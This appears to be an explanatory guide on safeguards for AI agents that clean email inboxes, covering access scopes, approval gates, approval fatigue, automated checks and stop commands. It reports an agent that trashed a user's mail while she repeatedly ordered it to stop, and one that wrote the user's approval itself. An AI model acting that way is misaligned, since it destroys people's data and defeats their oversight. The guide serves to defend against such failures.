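The most reliable safeguard is to give the agent no means of trashing or deleting mail. That limit holds even if the agent forgets its instructions and the owner approves every request without reading it. The other safeguards depend on the agent obeying a rule or a person paying attention, and both fail often enough that it makes sense to combine several safeguards.

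### What each safeguard depends on

Few safeguards protect against all three ways a cleanup can go wrong: losing mail permanently, moving a lot of mail to the trash, where the owner can still restore it, and archiving something that should have stayed in the inbox.

| | What it depends on | Permanent loss | Bulk trashing | Wrong archiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Wait for my approval" in the chat** | The model still has the instruction and obeys it | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
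| **The same rule in a saved file** | The software reloads the file and the model obeys it | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| **Approval gate** | The user reads the request | Prevents it if the user refuses | Prevents it if the user refuses | Prevents it if the user refuses |
| **Automated check** | A second model's judgment | Probably blocks it | May allow it | Probably allows it |
| **No permission to delete permanently** | The agent has no other way into the mailbox | Delays it until the trash expires | No effect | No effect |
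| **No tool for trashing or deleting** | The agent has no other way into the mailbox | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
| **Read-only access** | The agent has no other way into the mailbox | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |

Read-only access would have suited Yue's request for suggestions. Gmail's gmail.readonly scope lets an agent view messages but not move them. After reading the agent's suggestions, Yue could have granted it wider access or archived the mail herself.

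The safeguards in the last three rows work only if the agent has no other way into the mailbox. In Willison's description of Yue's screenshots, her agent worked on the mail by running "Exec" commands on her computer. An agent that can run any command, or use a browser where the owner is signed in to Gmail, may be able to get more access that way than through its mail tools.

An agent that can only archive may still put an unanswered email where its owner won't see it. A label with the date of the cleanup makes the archiving easy to undo in Gmail, and a record of each message's original folder does the same in Outlook.

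### Rules in a saved file

VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, writes in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that compaction can't remove the rules in instruction files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, because OpenClaw reloads these files from disk. VelvetShark still warns that "prompts aren't enforcement".

A saved rule can also fail to reach the model:

- OpenClaw shortens any of these files that exceeds 20,000 characters, so a rule in a long file may be missing. The command "/context list" shows which files it has cut.
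- A *sub-agent*, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, receives only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. Yue's agent saved its new rule about approval in MEMORY.md, so a sub-agent working on her mail wouldn't have it. AGENTS.md would have been a better place.

OpenClaw can also give the model a turn to save notes just before compaction. But a single large tool result, such as a list of many full emails, can overflow the context before that turn, and OpenClaw then skips it and compacts the history. VelvetShark recommends leaving more room for the note-saving turn, and compacting manually before giving an important instruction so that the instruction stays in the context as long as possible.

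VelvetShark reports that OpenClaw's developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February 2026, after Yue's case, and recommends version 2026.2.23 or later. A later change, OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets users choose which sections of AGENTS.md the software repeats after compaction. The defaults in the code were "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", so a rule about mail belongs under one of those headings unless the user changes the setting. Repeating a rule at that point probably helps, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

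### What should an approval request show?

An approval gate is a check in ordinary software that blocks an action until the user accepts it. In the inbox experiment, one agent wrote the user's approval itself, but doing that can't get a model past an approval gate. Help Net Security reports that in Claude Duet, the approval request sits outside the model, and nothing the agent reads can answer it.

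An approval step doesn't help much if the user can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them, which showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in products show a raw command on a single line.

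A gate that showed Yue her agent's "nuclear option" command would have revealed that the agent wanted to trash mail, but not how much or whose. A useful request for a mailbox would show:

- **The action and its deadline.** "Archive" or "move to Trash, where you can restore it until 31 March" is clearer than "clean up".
- **The number of messages**, both in this batch and in the cleanup so far.
- **The senders**, with a count for each. The request should point out any that the owner has replied to.
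- **A sample of messages**, chosen at random, plus those most likely to be mistakes, such as messages with attachments.

The running total matters because a batch of 100 looks harmless even when it is the fortieth. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applied the same idea to agents in general. Its user study of 80 volunteers included an interface that organised information around the combined consequences of an agent's actions.

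Ordinary software should count the messages and draw the sample, because the model that chose the messages would probably repeat its mistakes when describing them.

The approval should also cover a fixed list of messages, because a search such as "unread and older than 14 days" will match more mail tomorrow than it did today. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a similar protection for scripts. If OpenClaw has tied an approval to a particular file and that file changes before the command runs, it refuses to run the command.

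### Approval fatigue

An owner who has to approve every message will soon stop reading the requests. When Anthropic described Duet's safeguards, it acknowledged that "too many requests teach people to tap through them".

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

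The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than people watching their own mail. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in the result. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people get used to approving.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real work. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The agents may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable, but the drop in comments suggests that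 reviewers were also checking the code less carefully.

Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved users who had turned off all approval requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

#### One message or one batch at a time?

The evidence favours a few informative requests for approval over many small ones. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the gap must exist because most single actions are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that people read some requests before answering.

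If an agent asks about each of 8,000 messages separately, it makes 8,000 requests. Asking in batches of 100 reduces that to 80 requests, still well past the point where the testers caught only one in 20 dangerous commands. If the agent groups the mail by type and sender, ten requests might be enough.

A single approval request for the whole cleanup would go too far the other way, because one careless tap could affect all 8,000 messages. There is also some evidence against leaving approval to the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of them preferred it. The agent could ask about one group of senders first and use the answer to correct its plan for the rest.

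Archiving and trashing need separate requests. A user who has agreed to archive 2,000 newsletters hasn't agreed to lose them in a month.

#### Letting software do the checking

In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and the rate stayed flat however long the session was. It let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still get past the check.

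Neither rate is much evidence of how well a check would work on mail, because those commands were clearly dangerous, and the danger of trashing a contract that looks like a newsletter is less obvious. An automated check is therefore better at stopping an agent from emptying the trash than at detecting that the agent has picked the wrong messages.

People who use Claude for mail may soon depend on this check without having chosen it. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Most new sessions would then no longer default to the Gmail connector's usual request before each change, and owners who want it would have to select a stricter mode.

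### OpenClaw's approval gate

OpenClaw already had an approval gate when Yue's agent trashed her mail. The 20 January version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) describes how it works. A command runs on the user's computer only if the policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. Yue's agent used such commands, so a strict setting could have made it stop and ask. Her quoted posts don't show which setting she used.

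The default doesn't seem to have become stricter since. A later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval, which OpenClaw calls "YOLO mode", as "now the default host behavior". The current documentation still lists this as the default for commands that run directly on the user's machine. So if someone installs OpenClaw today and tells it in the chat to confirm first, there may be no approval step to enforce that instruction.

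OpenClaw has a stricter preset named "cautious", which users can switch on with a single command. The agent can then run commands from an allowed list but must ask before running any others. If nobody is available to answer, OpenClaw blocks the command, so an overnight cleanup would stop.

If the list of allowed commands includes a whole mail program, the agent can trash mail as freely as it can search it. OpenClaw lets users limit an entry to certain arguments, so they could allow only searches and have OpenClaw ask before running the program's other commands.

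The "always allow" button can also cover more than a user expects. For an ordinary command, OpenClaw limits the approval to the same command in the same folder. When the agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the button can permanently approve a connected tool with any arguments. If that tool moves mail to the trash, a user who clicks the button for one newsletter also lets the agent trash any other message in the mailbox without asking again.

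### Stopping an agent that has already started

Approval comes before an action, so it can't help an owner who approves a batch of 1,000 messages and notices a mistake after the first 50. The owner then needs a stop command that doesn't rely on the model to carry it out.

OpenClaw added more ways to stop its agent within days of Yue's post. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw", several similar phrases, and stop words in other languages as new commands (OpenClaw, 2026). That version also accepts punctuation at the end of a command, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", and treats the exact phrase "do not do that" as an order to stop.

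Yue had sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three as stop phrases. The developers would have had no reason to add phrases that already worked, so the software probably treated at least two of her orders as ordinary messages to the model. Before the list was expanded, the help text told users to send "/stop", according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. That command also clears waiting messages and stops any sub-agents.

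The new stop phrases work only when they are the whole message, so "Stop, that's my lease" goes to the model like any other text. By default, the model receives such a message the next time the software calls it, and a script already trashing 500 messages may finish first. Users can change this before a cleanup with "/queue interrupt", which makes any new message end the current run.

Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a separate command. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end them, but this relies on the agent they may be trying to stop. Shutting everything down on the computer, as Yue did, doesn't depend on the model. Duet's users can also disconnect an app, which cuts off the agent's new access to it.

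A stop command can't restore messages that an agent has already trashed, even if it works immediately. At five messages per second, an agent could trash 600 in the two minutes between Yue's first and last orders. Pausing after every 100 messages would limit the damage without requiring anyone to react quickly.

OpenClaw also cancels any pending approval for a command when the user stops the turn that requested it. A user who then taps "approve" on the old request by mistake won't restart the agent.

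### A staged cleanup of 8,000 messages

The safeguards work best together when the agent delays the step that can lose mail. Suppose an agent finds 8,000 old messages in a Gmail inbox that it thinks can go, and starts on 1 March:

1. It labels the candidates "Cleanup 1 March" and leaves them in the inbox.
2. Ordinary software picks 300 of them at random, and the owner looks through these for anything worth keeping.
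3. If there are no mistakes, the agent archives all 8,000 and keeps the label on them.
4. Nothing happens for 60 days. The owner can find any message with an ordinary search.
5. On 30 April, the agent asks for permission to trash the messages that the owner has never opened since. Gmail permanently deletes these on 30 May.

The agent needs only the gmail.modify scope for this, so it can't permanently delete anything itself. If it loses the plan during the 60 days, or its scheduled task fails, the mail stays in the archive.

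#### What the sample can establish

Let *p* be the share of the 8,000 messages that the owner would want to keep. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, or 80 messages. If the owner finds no messages to keep in the sample, the 95% upper bound on their number in the full set is therefore about 80, though there may be far fewer.

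One mistake in the sample raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or roughly 125 messages. The agent should then work out why it chose that message, remove similar ones from the candidates and draw a new sample.

The bound assumes that the owner spots every mistake, but reading 300 messages can also cause fatigue. If the owner notices only half the mistakes, a clean sample allows for about 160 mistakes in the full cleanup. The software could test the owner's attention by mixing in a few messages that the owner has starred. An owner who approves removing those isn't reading carefully enough for the result to be reliable.

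The sample must also be random. The 300 newest messages would say little about mail from five years ago.

A random sample is also a poor check on small groups of valuable mail. If 500 of the 8,000 messages come from people, banks and shops, the sample will contain only about 19 of them. Even if none of those 19 is a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate is almost 15%, or 73 of the 500. The owner would do better to look through all 500, which takes 25 minutes at three seconds each, and use the sample only for the newsletters.

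#### What the 60 days can establish

The waiting period can catch mistakes that the owner missed, but only if the agent can tell which messages the owner has opened. Gmail shows whether a message is unread but not when somebody last read it, so the agent can mark every candidate as unread when archiving it. If a message is marked as read on 30 April, somebody has opened it since then and found it useful, or at least thought it might be.

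Sixty days is too short for mail that people need only at tax time. The agent should therefore leave in the archive anything that looks like a record, such as a receipt or contract, and trash only newsletters and promotions.

#### Is it worth the trouble?

Staging a cleanup frees no storage for at least 60 days, and Gmail frees it only once the messages leave the trash. For most people this hardly matters, since 8,000 messages of 75 KB each take up only 4% of a free Google account. Someone whose account is full should start with the largest messages instead.

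Looking at 300 messages for three seconds each also takes the owner 15 minutes, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for all 8,000. Even 15 minutes is too much if the candidates are all promotions from ten shops that never send receipts from the same address. In that case, the agent can show the ten senders and the number of messages from each, and ask once whether it may move the messages to the trash.
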